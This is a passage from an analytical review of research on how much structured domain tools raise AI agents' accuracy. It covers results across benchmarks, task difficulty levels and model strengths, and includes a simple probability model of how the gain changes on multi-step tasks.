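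The calculator was also awkward to use. It was a web page with buttons, so the agent had to leave the site it was working on, enter the numbers and then return. A structured tool that could extract all the prices from a particular shop's pages and average them would have addressed more of the errors than a general calculator.

### Replacing the shell for Android builds

The machine-maintenance tools and clinical calculators contain methods that an agent might not be able to write. The tools in *Automating Android Build Repair* (Son, Ren and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, do only what the agent could already do in a shell. The paper studies Android projects that no longer build, meaning that their source code no longer turns into a working app. Most Android projects use a program called Gradle to build.

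Son and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro different sets of tools and up to 30 model calls to repair each of 184 build errors. In every condition, the agent could also read and edit files and search the web.

| Additional tools | Errors repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 49.2% |
| Shell | 54.3% |
| `run_gradle`, which runs any Gradle command | 55.8% |
| `run_build`, which runs only the standard build | 63.4% |
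| `run_build`, `run_gradle` and `change_java_version` | 74.0% |
| The same three tools and the shell | 70.7% |

The three tools are thin wrappers around shell commands and return exactly what the shell would. Yet replacing the shell with all three raised the share of errors the agent repaired by 20 percentage points, well beyond the margin of error of about 10 points. Adding the shell back lowered that share by 3 points, which could easily be chance, so the agent keeps most of the benefit when it also has the shell.

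Son and colleagues also ran both agents without the 30-call limit, which might have penalised the shell agent for taking longer. In that run, the agent with domain tools repaired 77.8% of errors caused by outdated build settings, and the standard shell agent repaired 40.9%. With the limit restored, GPT-5-Mini improved from 41.5% with the shell to 59.6% with the domain tools, so the effect isn't confined to one model.

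Telling the agent which shell commands to use helped much less, raising Gemini's score from 54.3% to 58.9%. Son and colleagues then disguised the domain tools by giving them names like `tool_A` and removing revealing words from their descriptions. The agent still repaired 64.9% of the errors, so about half of the gain over the shell remained, presumably because the agent had fewer irrelevant actions to choose from.

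The shell agent often tried the right commands at the wrong time. Changes to the version of Java used for the build made up 13.3% of its actions, compared with 0.6% for the agent with domain tools. In some cases, the shell agent got stuck because of misleading error messages or undid a correct repair.

Hellin and colleagues got a different result with models of buildings, where hand-made shortcuts added nothing to plain Python. Training data may explain the difference. Son and colleagues suspect that AI models' training data contains few examples of long Android repairs, while Hellin and colleagues think their models' training data included plenty of code for the library they used. If so, shortcuts help most with software that is rare in the training data, and some of that help could disappear as newer models train on more examples of it.

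### Data, methods, arguments and reliability

These studies suggest that a structured tool helps most when it provides data that a search can't reach or runs a method that the agent can't easily write and check. The large gains that Yu and colleagues found in chemistry fit this pattern, because a model is poor at predicting reactions and the tool contains a trained predictor. A plain calculator does neither for a model that is already good at arithmetic. The Android tools also do neither, so their gain must come from making the right action easier to take.

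Tools with more arguments are harder to call correctly. Du and colleagues attribute 22.4% of failures on their benchmark to agents calling a tool incorrectly or choosing the wrong one. Incorrect calls were more common in medicine and in tasks across several fields, where the tools take more arguments.

Long arguments can also cause trouble. In *PHMForge*, one tool measures the error of a set of forecasts, but the agent has to pass in every forecast as text. Mistral Medium, a mid-sized model, cut off lists of 100 numbers and failed all five scenarios on remaining life. Llama 4 Maverick split the lists into pieces, combined the results and solved three of the five. A tool that accepted a file name would have avoided the problem for both models.

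A tool can have too few arguments. Bechard and colleagues' office agents failed some tasks because their tools didn't accept every field the tasks required. The standard Android build needs few options because the command is the same each time. An electricity-price tool, however, needs at least a location, a market and a date. Leaving out the market would make the tool easier to call but useless for half the questions.

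Every added tool also gives the agent another option. Du and colleagues found more wrong tool choices in finance, which has 29 tools, and in tasks across several fields. Li and colleagues normally include a few plausible but irrelevant tools in each scenario, and removing them raised completion by 12.4 points. Some agents called a weather tool whenever a question mentioned "environmental conditions". A developer who adds every tool that might be useful could lose a good part of the gain from the useful ones.

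Finally, a tool's output has to be reliable, because an agent often has no way to check it. *AgentMD* reports that a sample of 100 medical calculators, written by an AI agent from research abstracts, passed 91.6% of its tests. That is a good result for automated work, but about one test in twelve failed. A faulty calculator can return a plausible risk score, and it will make the same mistake for every similar patient.

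Tools do less harm if they report their failures. Most of the battery forecasters in *PHMForge* return −1, a confidence of zero and an error message when something goes wrong, so the agent can try another one. But this didn't catch a failure in one forecaster, Chronos. Its forecast for one battery never reached the point at which the battery counts as worn out, even after 320 simulated cycles, and it returned the furthest point of the forecast as the battery's remaining life.

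### Testing general tools, domain tools and both

To find out whether structured tools are worth adding, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same tasks with general tools alone, with domain tools alone, and with both. The table shows how closely the existing studies follow this design.

| Study and model | General tools only | Domain tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, four single fields, GPT-5 | 39.5% | 39.7% | Not tested |
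| Du and colleagues, several fields at once, GPT-5 | 41.8% | Not tested | 39.8% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 25% | Not tested | 80.8% |
| Son and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.3% | 74.0% | 70.7% |

The study by Son and colleagues is the only one that fills all three columns, and even its "domain only" agent could search the web and edit files. It also covers only one kind of software repair, where the domain tools add no data. The energy benchmark would be a good place to repeat the experiment, since its agents can already use market databases, web search and Python.

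The choice of tasks would matter as much as the choice of tools. Researchers should use questions that analysts or doctors have asked, and keep them whether or not a search agent can answer them. The reference answers should come from measured outcomes or independent experts, so that a sound method doesn't lose points for differing from the tool's method. Every agent should have the same limits on steps and cost.

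The experiment would need several hundred tasks. Suppose that adding domain tools to a general agent corrects wrong answers on 20% of the tasks and makes correct answers wrong on 10%. The net gain is 10 percentage points, and 450 tasks would give a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Measuring the gain separately on easy, medium and hard tasks with the same precision would take about 450 tasks in each tier.

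The difference between "both" and "general only" would show what the domain tools add. If "both" scored lower than "domain only", as it did by a small margin in the Android study, the general tools would be reducing performance. Researchers should also record how often the agent calls each tool, because a tool it never calls needs a different fix from one it calls without benefit.

The result would be more useful with a fourth condition, in which the researchers give the general agent the raw data behind the domain tools, such as a file of ERCOT prices or a battery's measurements, and let it write its own code. If it then did as well as the agent with both sets of tools, developers could provide the data instead of building the tools. If it still did worse, the extra accuracy would have to come from the tools' methods or their simpler interface, and the tools would be worth building.

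## How the gain changes from easy to hard tasks

Few studies have tested the same agent with and without tools on both easy and hard tasks. Akinpelu and colleagues' comparison on energy tasks, for example, included no easy ones. Many more studies report only an agent's accuracy with tools at each difficulty level.

### Scientific tasks with more steps

SciAgentBench, the benchmark that Shen and colleagues built on SciAgentGym, has 1,780 tools and 259 tasks in physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences. Fifty-four tasks take up to three steps, 126 take four to seven, and 79 take eight or more. Most tasks have several sub-questions, and an agent succeeds only if it gets all of them right. The agent sees only the tools relevant to its task, so it doesn't have to search all 1,780.

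The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of the models completed.

| Model | Up to 3 steps, with tools | 4 to 7 steps, with tools | 8 or more steps, with tools | All tasks, with tools | All tasks, no tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.8 | 38.4 | 34.6 | 41.3 | 32.3 | 9.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 50.0 | 43.9 | 28.6 | 40.3 | 30.4 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.4 | 36.5 | 20.3 | 35.9 | 22.4 | 13.5 |
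| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 57.1 | 22.6 | 4.6 | 23.9 | 23.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 36.0 | 17.4 | 9.2 | 18.7 | 17.1 | 1.6 |
| Average of 19 models | 47.4 | 28.0 | 16.4 | 28.3 | 23.3 | 4.9 |

The average includes two models that Shen and colleagues had trained to use these tools. Without those two, the average gain is 4.7 points.

Average success with tools falls by 31 points from the shortest tasks to the longest, but the models probably do worse on long tasks without tools too. Shen and colleagues break down the scores without tools by scientific field, not by number of steps, so the gain from tools at each task length is unknown.

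The published averages are consistent with many different splits of the gain between easy and hard tasks. The next table shows two invented sets of scores without tools, both of which give an average gain of 4.9 points.

| Steps | With tools (real) | Without tools, case A | Gain, case A | Without tools, case B | Gain, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 47.4 | 35.4 | 12.0 | 46.4 | 1.0 |
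| 4 to 7 | 28.0 | 24.0 | 4.0 | 24.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 or more | 16.4 | 14.9 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 9.0 |

Cases A and B have the same scores with tools. In case A, the tools barely help on long tasks, while in case B they more than double the success rate on long tasks and barely help on short ones.

The gain can't be larger than the accuracy with tools, so on the longest tasks it averages at most 16.4 points. Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct did about as well as GPT-5 on the shortest tasks but completed only 4.6% of the longest, so its gain on the longest tasks is at most 4.6 points. GPT-5's gain on them could be anything up to 34.6 points.

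Models have more room to improve in fields where they score low without tools, but the gain can still be small. The average gain was 8.4 points in the life sciences, where the models got 11.7% right without tools, and only 3.7 points in materials science, where they got 15.3%. Shen and colleagues say that many life-science tasks need database queries and specialised calculations that a model can't do from memory. In one task, the model has to judge how hard it would be to replace one plasmid, a small ring of DNA, with another in a bacterium. Knowing that a cell holds about 500 copies of the first plasmid and about 15 of the second helps the model judge this.

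Two details of the test affect the gain. Shen and colleagues filtered out tasks that leading models could do, so even the short tasks leave plenty of room for improvement. They also left out runs that gave no response after repeated attempts, so the scores with and without tools may cover slightly different tasks.

### Ignored errors and repeated calls

Shen and colleagues analysed 6,617 failed tool calls to find out why agents do badly on long tasks. Models changed their next action after only 32.9% of failures. Otherwise, they repeated exactly the same call, which nearly always failed again. Changing the call didn't help much either. When models kept the same tool but changed the arguments, the new call worked 6.6% of the time. When they switched to another tool or approach, the next step worked 15.3% of the time. These percentages are medians across the models.

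In one engineering task, the agent had to find the largest twisting force that a steel rod inside an aluminium tube could take. It sensibly began by computing the stress in each metal for one trial force. It then needed to scale the force up until one metal reached its limit, but it called the same stress calculator with the same two sets of numbers from its seventh round to its fiftieth, when the software stopped it.

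Another task was to count the chlorine atoms in a compound from a chart of the masses of its fragments. GPT-5 read the ratio of two peaks as 0.33, called the tool once and got the correct answer of one. GLM-4.6V extracted the same peaks repeatedly, then started making calls with no arguments, and used up its 50 rounds without giving an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro made only three calls, but it misread the ratio as 0.65, so the tool returned two atoms.

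Success didn't generally rise with the number of tool calls. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.6 calls per task and completed 23.4% of tasks, while GPT-5 averaged 3.4 calls and completed 41.3%. Across all models, the correlation between the number of calls and success was weakly negative, at −0.18. This doesn't show that extra calls do harm, since an agent that is struggling with a task will make more of them.

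Shen and colleagues also measured how often a model took a correct action immediately after a mistake. For Claude Sonnet 4, this recovery rate was 40% at steps 2 and 3, 57% at steps 6 and 7, 9% at steps 8 and 9, and 63% at steps 10 to 12. They interpret the dip as a difficult phase in the middle of a task. The dip could also be noise, because only some runs last that long and contain a mistake at that point. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate fell from 29% to 10% and stayed low, a simpler pattern that is easier to believe.

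Faulty tools cause some of the failures. Shen and colleagues accepted a tool if it passed at least 75% of its automated tests. In a task about light reflecting off a thin film, Claude Sonnet 4's first call failed because the tool produced output that the software couldn't pass back. The agent used another tool and still got the right answer. Longer tasks involve more calls, which gives the agent more chances to encounter a faulty tool.

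A model without tools can't get stuck repeating a tool call, so these failures are a drawback of using tools. They seem likely to become more common as tasks get longer, which would reduce the gain on long tasks, but this is a guess because the error counts aren't separated by tier.

### Puzzles where the gain holds up

*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of tools on two difficulty levels of the same puzzle, Bridges. The player connects numbered islands on a grid with horizontal and vertical bridges. Every island must have as many bridges as its number, no bridges may cross, and all the islands must form one connected group. Medium puzzles use a 7×7 grid and hard ones a 10×10 grid.

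The tools let the agent place a bridge, and they return facts about the board, such as how many bridges each island still needs and which moves are legal, but they do not solve the puzzle. They are structured and made for one puzzle, so they are closer to domain tools than to web search or code, though they supply no outside data.

With the full set of tools, DeepSeek V3.2 went from 80% to 92% on medium puzzles and from 40% to 50% on hard ones. The gains of 12 and 10 points are similar, but each tier has only 50 puzzles, so the margins of error are about 13 and 19 points. The medium baseline is also uncertain, because Maniparambil and colleagues report 88% for the same model in their main results, which would cut the medium gain to 4 points.

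The model solved 94% of the easy Bridges puzzles without tools, so tools could have added at most 6 percentage points there. The gain may be larger on medium and hard puzzles simply because the easy ones left so little room for improvement.

The tools closed much more of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score on medium puzzles than on hard ones. On the medium puzzles, using the 80% baseline, they closed 12 of the 20 points, or 60%. On the hard ones, they closed 10 of 60, or 17%. The tools therefore fix most of what goes wrong on medium puzzles but not on hard ones. For a developer who wants to know how many more puzzles the agent will solve, the gain in points is the more useful measure.

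The choice of tools mattered a great deal on the hard puzzles:

| Tools | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Place a bridge, redraw the board | 26% |
| The same, plus a numerical summary of each island | 42% |
| The same, plus a list of legal moves | 44% |
| The same, plus the groups of connected islands | 48% |
| The same, plus links that could join the groups | 50% |

With only the tools for placing bridges and redrawing the board, the agent scored 14 points lower than with no tools. It redrew the board an average of 12.5 times per puzzle and tended to place bridges and then backtrack. In principle, the drawing contains everything in the numerical summary, but the model had trouble counting bridges from it. Removing the redraw tool from the third row's set raised the score from 42% to 46%, but that difference is two puzzles, so it is weak evidence by itself.

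An even simpler change, reformatting the input, improved accuracy more than any of the tools. Maniparambil and colleagues gave the same model the starting grid as rows of comma-separated numbers instead of a drawing made of text characters. Without tools, it solved all the easy and medium puzzles and 74% of the hard ones. A language model reads text in chunks that can cut across the cells of a drawn grid, and the commas keep the cells apart. The tools' 10-point gain on hard puzzles was therefore measured against a baseline with a poor input format, and they might have added much less with the better one.

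*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of problems and uses a program to generate new ones for each test. The easy suite has arithmetic and basic statistics, the medium suite has number sequences, and the hard suite has puzzles such as Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. The tools include code execution and logical constraint solvers, which are general rather than domain-specific.

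With tools, GPT-5 scored 97.3% on the easy suite, 81.7% on the medium one and 71.7% on the hard one. Its overall accuracy, the average of the three, was 16.8% lower without tools. Most of that gain probably comes from the medium and hard suites. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 88.2% on the easy suite, apparently without tools, since the leaderboard marks only the GPT-5 models as having used them. If GPT-5 without tools can at least match that score, tools add at most about 9 points on the easy suite. The gains on the other two suites must then average at least about 21 points, or about 17 if the 16.8% is a relative drop rather than percentage points.

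These problems suit code unusually well. A short program can reliably try millions of Sudoku positions, while a model reasoning in words has to keep track of the whole grid. Srivastava and colleagues found that models often did well on small versions of such puzzles but much worse on larger ones. The models solved 80% to 90% of 4×4 Sudokus but under 10% of 9×9 ones. A program that solves the small version can usually solve the large one too, so the gain can grow with difficulty. A hard question about the electricity market is different because the agent also has to decide what to compute.

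### More room for improvement on hard tasks

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark built around the difference between tasks that need a tool and tasks that don't. It has 18 kinds of task, each at three levels of difficulty. An easy calculation is 20 + 20, and a hard one is multiplying two numbers in the billions. An easy history task is to give the year of the first moon landing, and a hard one is to give the year of a treaty that exists only in the benchmark's database.

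Sun and colleagues tested six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the averages. For the last column, they left the tools available but told the models not to use any.

| Tier | Accuracy without tools | Headroom in points | Points lost when told not to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69.4% | 30.6 | 18.1 |
| Medium | 54.4% | 45.6 | 26.7 |
| Hard | 15.5% | 84.5 | 41.4 |

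The last column measures the gain on each tier almost directly, and the gain more than doubles from easy to hard. The true gains are probably larger, because the models made some tool calls even when told not to. The column covers only the 15 kinds of task that don't require a chain of calls. With 750 tasks per tier and three runs of each, the pattern can't be due to chance.

Sun and colleagues designed their hard tasks so that models would almost always fail without a tool, and most of these tasks need only one or two tool calls. Their experiment shows that the gain grows when tasks are hard because the model lacks a fact or can't do a calculation. It doesn't test tasks like those in SciAgentBench, which are hard because the agent has to carry results through eight or more steps.

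Zeng and colleagues' arithmetic test showed a similar pattern. Tools improved accuracy only on the problems that the models usually failed without them, although chance contributed to this result. In all these cases, the tools had less room to improve accuracy on the easy tasks.

### Tasks that are hard for people or for agents

GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, sorts its 466 questions into three levels of difficulty. According to *AIOS* (2024), first-level questions take up to five steps and very few tools, second-level questions take five to ten steps and several tools, and third-level questions take long sequences of steps and many different tools.

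The step counts come from the people who wrote the questions. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on an agent built for GAIA, points out that an agent may struggle with things people find easy, such as recognising something in a picture or using a web page. The agent's developers therefore re-sorted the questions into four levels by how often their own agent solved them.

Sorting questions by whether the agent fails them with its tools makes sense for finding its weak spots, but it would distort a comparison of gains. Accuracy with tools is then low on the hardest level by definition, so the gain will look small. Sorting by failures without tools makes the gain look large instead. Sorting by the number of steps in a reference solution, or by the time an expert needs, avoids both problems. So would sorting by the results of a different model, as long as it isn't too similar to the one being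 tested.

### A simple model of long tasks

A little arithmetic shows how the same tool could produce a growing gain in one study and a shrinking one in another. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which have to succeed, and each step succeeds independently of the others. The chance of success at each step is p with the tool and q without it. The chance of completing the task is then pⁿ with the tool and qⁿ without it, so

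gain = pⁿ − qⁿ.

The next table uses p = 0.95 and q = 0.8. These numbers are only an illustration and don't come from any study.

| Steps | With the tool | Without it | Gain in points | Ratio | Share of failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 15 | 1.2 | 75% |
| 3 | 86% | 51% | 35 | 1.7 | 71% |
| 8 | 66% | 17% | 50 | 4.0 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% | 1% | 35 | 31 | 35% |
| 40 | 13% | 0.01% | 13 | 967 | 13% |

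On a one-step task, the agent without the tool is usually right, so the tool can't improve accuracy much. As steps are added, the agent's small disadvantage at each step builds up and the gain from the tool grows. By 20 steps, the agent without the tool almost never finishes, so its score can barely fall further. The score of the agent with the tool can still fall, so the gain shrinks.

To find the peak, treat n as a continuous number and set the derivative of the gain to zero:

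pⁿ ln p − qⁿ ln q = 0.

Rearranging gives (p/q)ⁿ = ln q / ln p, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(ln q / ln p) / ln(p/q).

For p = 0.95 and q = 0.8, the peak comes at 1.470 / 0.172, or about 8.6 steps. If both agents were more reliable, with p = 0.99 and q = 0.95, it would come much later, at about 40 steps.

The last three columns measure the same results but change differently as tasks get harder, so studies could reach opposite conclusions from identical data by reporting different columns. The gain in points rises and then falls. The ratio of the two scores, (p/q)ⁿ, rises without limit, so someone who reported only ratios could say that the tool becomes nearly a thousand times as useful. The share of failures fixed falls from the start.

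Whether the gain appears to grow or shrink with difficulty also depends on where a benchmark's tiers lie on this curve. It would grow between three-step and eight-step tasks, then fall sharply between eight-step and forty-step tasks.

### What the model leaves out

Real tools rarely help equally at every step. Suppose a tool raises the chance of success from q = 80% to p = 95% at only one step of an n-step task, and the other steps stay at 80%. The gain is then qⁿ⁻¹ × (p − q), which is 15 points for one step, 10 for three and 3 for eight. It shrinks with each added step, without first rising. A price database might behave this way in a long financial analysis if it provides one of the numbers but not the reasoning that connects them.

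The model also leaves out errors in using the tools. If one step in ten fails because the agent passes a bad argument or misreads a result, the chance of success per step falls from 0.95 to 0.855. That is still above the 0.8 without tools, but the largest possible gain drops from 50 points to 13, at about five steps. If these errors brought the chance below 0.8, the tool would lower accuracy on tasks of every length.

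Recovering from errors would increase the gain. If an agent noticed and repaired half of its failed steps, its success rate per step would rise from 95% to 97.5%. On a 20-step task, its gain over an agent with neither the tool nor any way to recover would rise from 35 to 59 percentage points. Judging by SciAgentBench, few of the models tested could reliably notice and repair their failed steps.

Finally, steps aren't independent, and longer tasks don't consist of the same steps as short ones. If SciAgentBench's shortest tasks had two steps on average, a success rate of 47.4% would mean a 69% chance of completing each step. At that rate, models would complete about 3% of nine-step tasks, but they completed 16.4% of the longest tasks. One likely reason is that a filter removed tasks leading models could do, so the short tasks that remained probably have an unusually difficult step.

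### Three calls in a row

When2Tool allows a rough check of the model, because three of its 18 kinds of task need a chain of three calls. In an easy chain, the agent computes x = 40 − 10, then y = x + 5, then z = y − 19. If each step were as hard as a task from the other 15 kinds, and independent of the other steps, accuracy on the chains would be the cube of accuracy on those 15 kinds.

| Model | Simpler tasks | Predicted for chains | Actual on chains |
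|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 69% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 71% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 82% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 83% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 50% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 57% | 62.4% |

Four of the six models beat the prediction, partly because the links in an easy chain are all easy, so a model that can do one can usually do all three. The prediction is also rough because the chains cover only calculation, lookup and running code, while the simpler tasks are more varied.

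Qwen3-1.7B did nearly as well as Qwen3-4B on the simpler tasks but completed only about a fifth of the chains. At least for a small model, success at single calls is a poor predictor of success at three in a row. Most of its failures involved how it used the tools. When Sun and colleagues told it to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, and to use tools sparingly, its accuracy rose from 21.2% to 60.6% and its calls fell from 1,180 to 175 over 450 tasks.

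Tools also seem to add less as tasks get longer. Telling the models not to use tools lowered their scores by an average of 12 points on the chains, compared with 29 on the simpler tasks. Qwen3-1.7B scored 5.5 points higher on the chains when told not to use tools. However, some of the models ignored the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B still made 639 tool calls over the 450 chains, so the comparison understates its gain from tools.

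Qwen3-4B followed the instruction almost completely, making only 13 calls, and its accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 75.9% because it could already do most of the chains without help. So even here, a smaller gain on longer tasks may partly reflect less room to improve, and chains of three links are too short to show what happens with twenty.

### When the gain shrinks, and how to find out

Tools add little accuracy on tasks the model can already do, such as the easy Bridges puzzles for DeepSeek. A short task can still be hard for a model. Naming a molecule takes one call, but the models Yu and colleagues tested could hardly do it without a tool. Some of the largest gains in the literature are on short tasks like this.

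On hard tasks, the gain should shrink when the tool helps with only a few of the steps, or when the agent makes too many mistakes with the tool to finish a task that it can't finish without the tool either. The gain should last when the tool handles most of the difficult steps, as code can in a large Sudoku. The evidence so far fits this account, but much of it comes from tests that use puzzles and invented facts. Nobody has published a good comparison of the gain across difficulty levels for long professional tasks with domain tools.

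Shen and colleagues could fill part of the gap without new runs by splitting their existing no-tools scores by tier. The result for any one model would be imprecise. GPT-5's gain would have a margin of error of roughly 19 points on the 54 shortest tasks and 14 on the 79 longest, so the difference between the two gains would be uncertain by about 23 points. Averaging over the 19 models would reduce the uncertainty, but by less than if each model had attempted different tasks.

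A new study could separate the difficulty of longer tasks from the difficulty of obscure facts by making each task contain the one before it. An energy benchmark might ask for the average price at one hub in one month, then for the hub with the largest price rise over a year, and then for the battery that would have earned the most at that hub. If the gain from tools fell along this series, the cause would have to be the length of the task or the added steps, not a more obscure starting fact.

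For each tier, the researchers should report how many tasks the agent solved only with the tools, only without them, both ways and neither way. A gain of 10 points can mean that, out of a hundred tasks, the agent solved 12 only with the tools and 2 only without them, or 30 only with them and 20 only without them. In the second case, an agent that used the tools only on tasks where they helped could gain up to 30 points.

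They should also record the step at which each failed run first went wrong. If the runs failed mostly at steps that involve no tool, better tools wouldn't help much. If they failed mostly at the tool calls, the agent would need clearer tool descriptions or better error handling.

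## Whether stronger models still gain

Developers replace their models every few months, so a gain measured on one model is useful to them only if later models gain too. A stronger model may need a tool less because it can do the work itself. Or it may gain more because it makes fewer mistakes in calling the tool and acting on the result.

A stronger model has to use tools much better than a weaker one to gain as much, because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break. The gain is f × (1 − a) − b × a. Suppose a model gets 40% of tasks right on its own (a), and tools fix 30% of its wrong answers (f) and break 5% of its right ones (b). The gain is 18 − 2 = 16 points. If a stronger model gets 70% right on its own and uses the tools no better, the gain is only 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 points. Even if the tools broke none of its right answers, they would have to fix 53% of its wrong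 ones for it to gain 16 points.

### Two toolboxes on fifteen benchmarks

In *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-5-mini on 15 benchmarks covering visual puzzles, mathematics, science, medicine and the text questions from GAIA. They tested each model without tools, with 13 tools from the earlier OctoTools project, and with 42 tools from their own collection, OpenTools. Both collections mix general tools, such as web search, with specialised ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models used the tools in a ReAct loop.

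| Tools | GPT-4o-mini, all 15 | GPT-5-mini, all 15 | GPT-4o-mini, GAIA only | GPT-5-mini, GAIA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 73.5 | 5.5 | 21.4 |
| OctoTools | 49.3 | 74.2 | 14.2 | 52.0 |
| OpenTools | 58.2 | 78.1 | 28.5 | 55.9 |

On average, the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, gained far more than GPT-5-mini. OctoTools added 7 points for GPT-4o-mini and less than 1 point for GPT-5-mini, a relative rise of about 1%. OpenTools added 16 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.6 for GPT-5-mini.

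On GAIA, however, the stronger model, GPT-5-mini, gained more than GPT-4o-mini, by 31 points to 9 with OctoTools and 35 to 23 with OpenTools. Without GAIA, GPT-5-mini's average falls from 77.2% to 75.8% with OctoTools. Its tiny overall gain with OctoTools therefore combines a small loss on questions it could mostly answer already with a large gain on questions that often need web research.

OpenTools also beat OctoTools in the two other agent designs that Dang and colleagues tried, one with a separate planner and one with a team of agents. With OctoTools, GPT-5-mini scored 71.1% and 71.7% in these designs, below the 73.5% it scored without tools. With OpenTools, it scored 75.8% and 75.2%.

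Dang and colleagues think these improvements show the value of reliable tools. But OpenTools also has three times as many tools as OctoTools. They used a greedy search to pick a subset of the OpenTools tools for each benchmark, while for OctoTools they used subsets from the original project. Better coverage or a closer fit to the benchmarks could explain much of the difference.

### Web agents and the authors of their tools

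The paper on SkillWeaver, a web-agent system in which a model writes its own tools for websites, concluded that weaker models benefit more than stronger ones. The paper on WALT, a similar system, found the opposite. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in both systems and in a third, Hybrid-Agent, whose tools are programming interfaces that people wrote for the websites.

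Hybrid-Agent, SkillWeaver and WALT were all tested on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites that include a shop, a forum and a map. All the agents could already operate a browser. Hybrid-Agent adds an average of 437 tools per site, SkillWeaver adds 88 written by GPT-4o, and WALT adds 8 written by GPT-5-mini. The tools in SkillWeaver and WALT mostly package steps an agent could carry out in the browser. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without and with the added tools.

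| Model | Hybrid-Agent (tools by people) | WALT (tools by GPT-5-mini) | SkillWeaver (tools by GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5 → 49.9 | 52.9 → 50.9 | 39.2 → 37.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3 → 38.9 | 46.2 → 46.0 | 26.0 → 27.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2 → 42.7 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 32.8 → 30.4 |
| Mistral Large | 16.6 → 31.2 | 35.3 → 40.2 | 23.6 → 22.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1 → 22.5 | 24.4 → 28.6 | 11.0 → 13.1 |

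The human-made tools raised every model's score by 12 to 20 points, and the gain was not clearly related to the model's strength. GPT-5-mini wrote WALT's tools, which helped only the three models whose scores without tools were lower than GPT-5-mini's. With SkillWeaver, only GPT-5-nano gained on both WebArena and a second benchmark with more visual tasks. There are about 760 tasks, so a change of 2 points could easily be chance, but the pattern is similar on both benchmarks.

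Lou and colleagues then had different models write the tools. On the forum, tools that GPT-5 wrote for WALT raised GPT-5-nano from 17.5% to 29.8% and GPT-5-mini from 38.6% to 43.0%. GPT-5 barely changed, going from 47.4% to 48.2%. With tools written by the older GPT-4o, GPT-5 dropped to 37.7%. The forum has just over 100 tasks, so these figures are imprecise, but the direction makes sense. A tool that a model writes from its own browsing contains steps that model could already work out, so the tool mainly helps models that couldn't work them out themselves.

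However, tools written by a stronger author don't always help a weak model. GLM 4.5 Air became less accurate when Hellin and colleagues gave it hand-made tools for building models.

The gains from human-made tools also depend on the baseline. On nearly the same tasks, all five models completed more in WALT without added tools than in Hybrid-Agent with hundreds of them. One likely reason is that WALT shows the agent screenshots, while Hybrid-Agent gives it only text. When Lou and colleagues added screenshots to Hybrid-Agent, GPT-5's gain from the tools fell from 10.9 to 6.0 points on the shop's administration site and from 18.8 to 16.0 on the forum, so part of the original gain came from making up for the agent's poor view of the page.

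Strong models can still benefit from what a weaker model has learned if they don't have to follow it exactly. Lou and colleagues rewrote SkillWeaver's tools as plain-language instructions. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the original tools or no tools, probably because it could adapt or ignore the instructions. GPT-5-nano did not benefit in the same way, and could do better with tools it only had to run.

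### Simulated and real robots

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*, gave eight models more than 100 tools for controlling robots. Some detect objects or record their locations, and others plan routes or grips. These are domain-specific tools, and many contain their own trained model. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of the models completed in two simulations, EB-ALFRED (household tasks) and EB-Navigation.

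| Model | EB-ALFRED, no tools | EB-ALFRED, with tools | EB-Navigation, no tools | EB-Navigation, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 72 | 42 | 80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37 | 77 | 40 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 76 | 46 | 83 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 81 | 57 | 85 |
| Claude 4.6 | 81 | 92 | 62 | 85 |

With the tools, Qwen3-8B gained 52 points on EB-ALFRED and Claude 4.6 gained 11. Most of this difference arises because Claude had fewer failures to fix and could have gained at most 19 points. For all eight models, the gain was between 50% and 65% of the tasks the model failed without tools, so the tools were roughly as effective for the strong models as for the weak ones.

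On EB-Navigation, the eight models scored 35% to 62% without tools and 80% to 85% with them. The tools seem to determine the final score there, much as the reaction predictor did for the chemistry agents Yu and colleagues tested.

Qwen3-8B's large gain is surprising. In a separate test of tool use, it chose the correct next action after reading a tool's output only 4% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-5. Either the model had little to decide when using the household tools, or the separate test was too strict about which action counted as correct.

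On EB-Habitat, another simulation, all eight models had exactly the same score on long tasks with and without tools. Six of the eight also did on EB-ALFRED. Separate runs are unlikely to match this often by chance, so the tools probably played no part in those runs, and the scores are only weak evidence that tools can't help on long tasks. On EB-Navigation, by contrast, the average gain was largest on long tasks, at 54 points.

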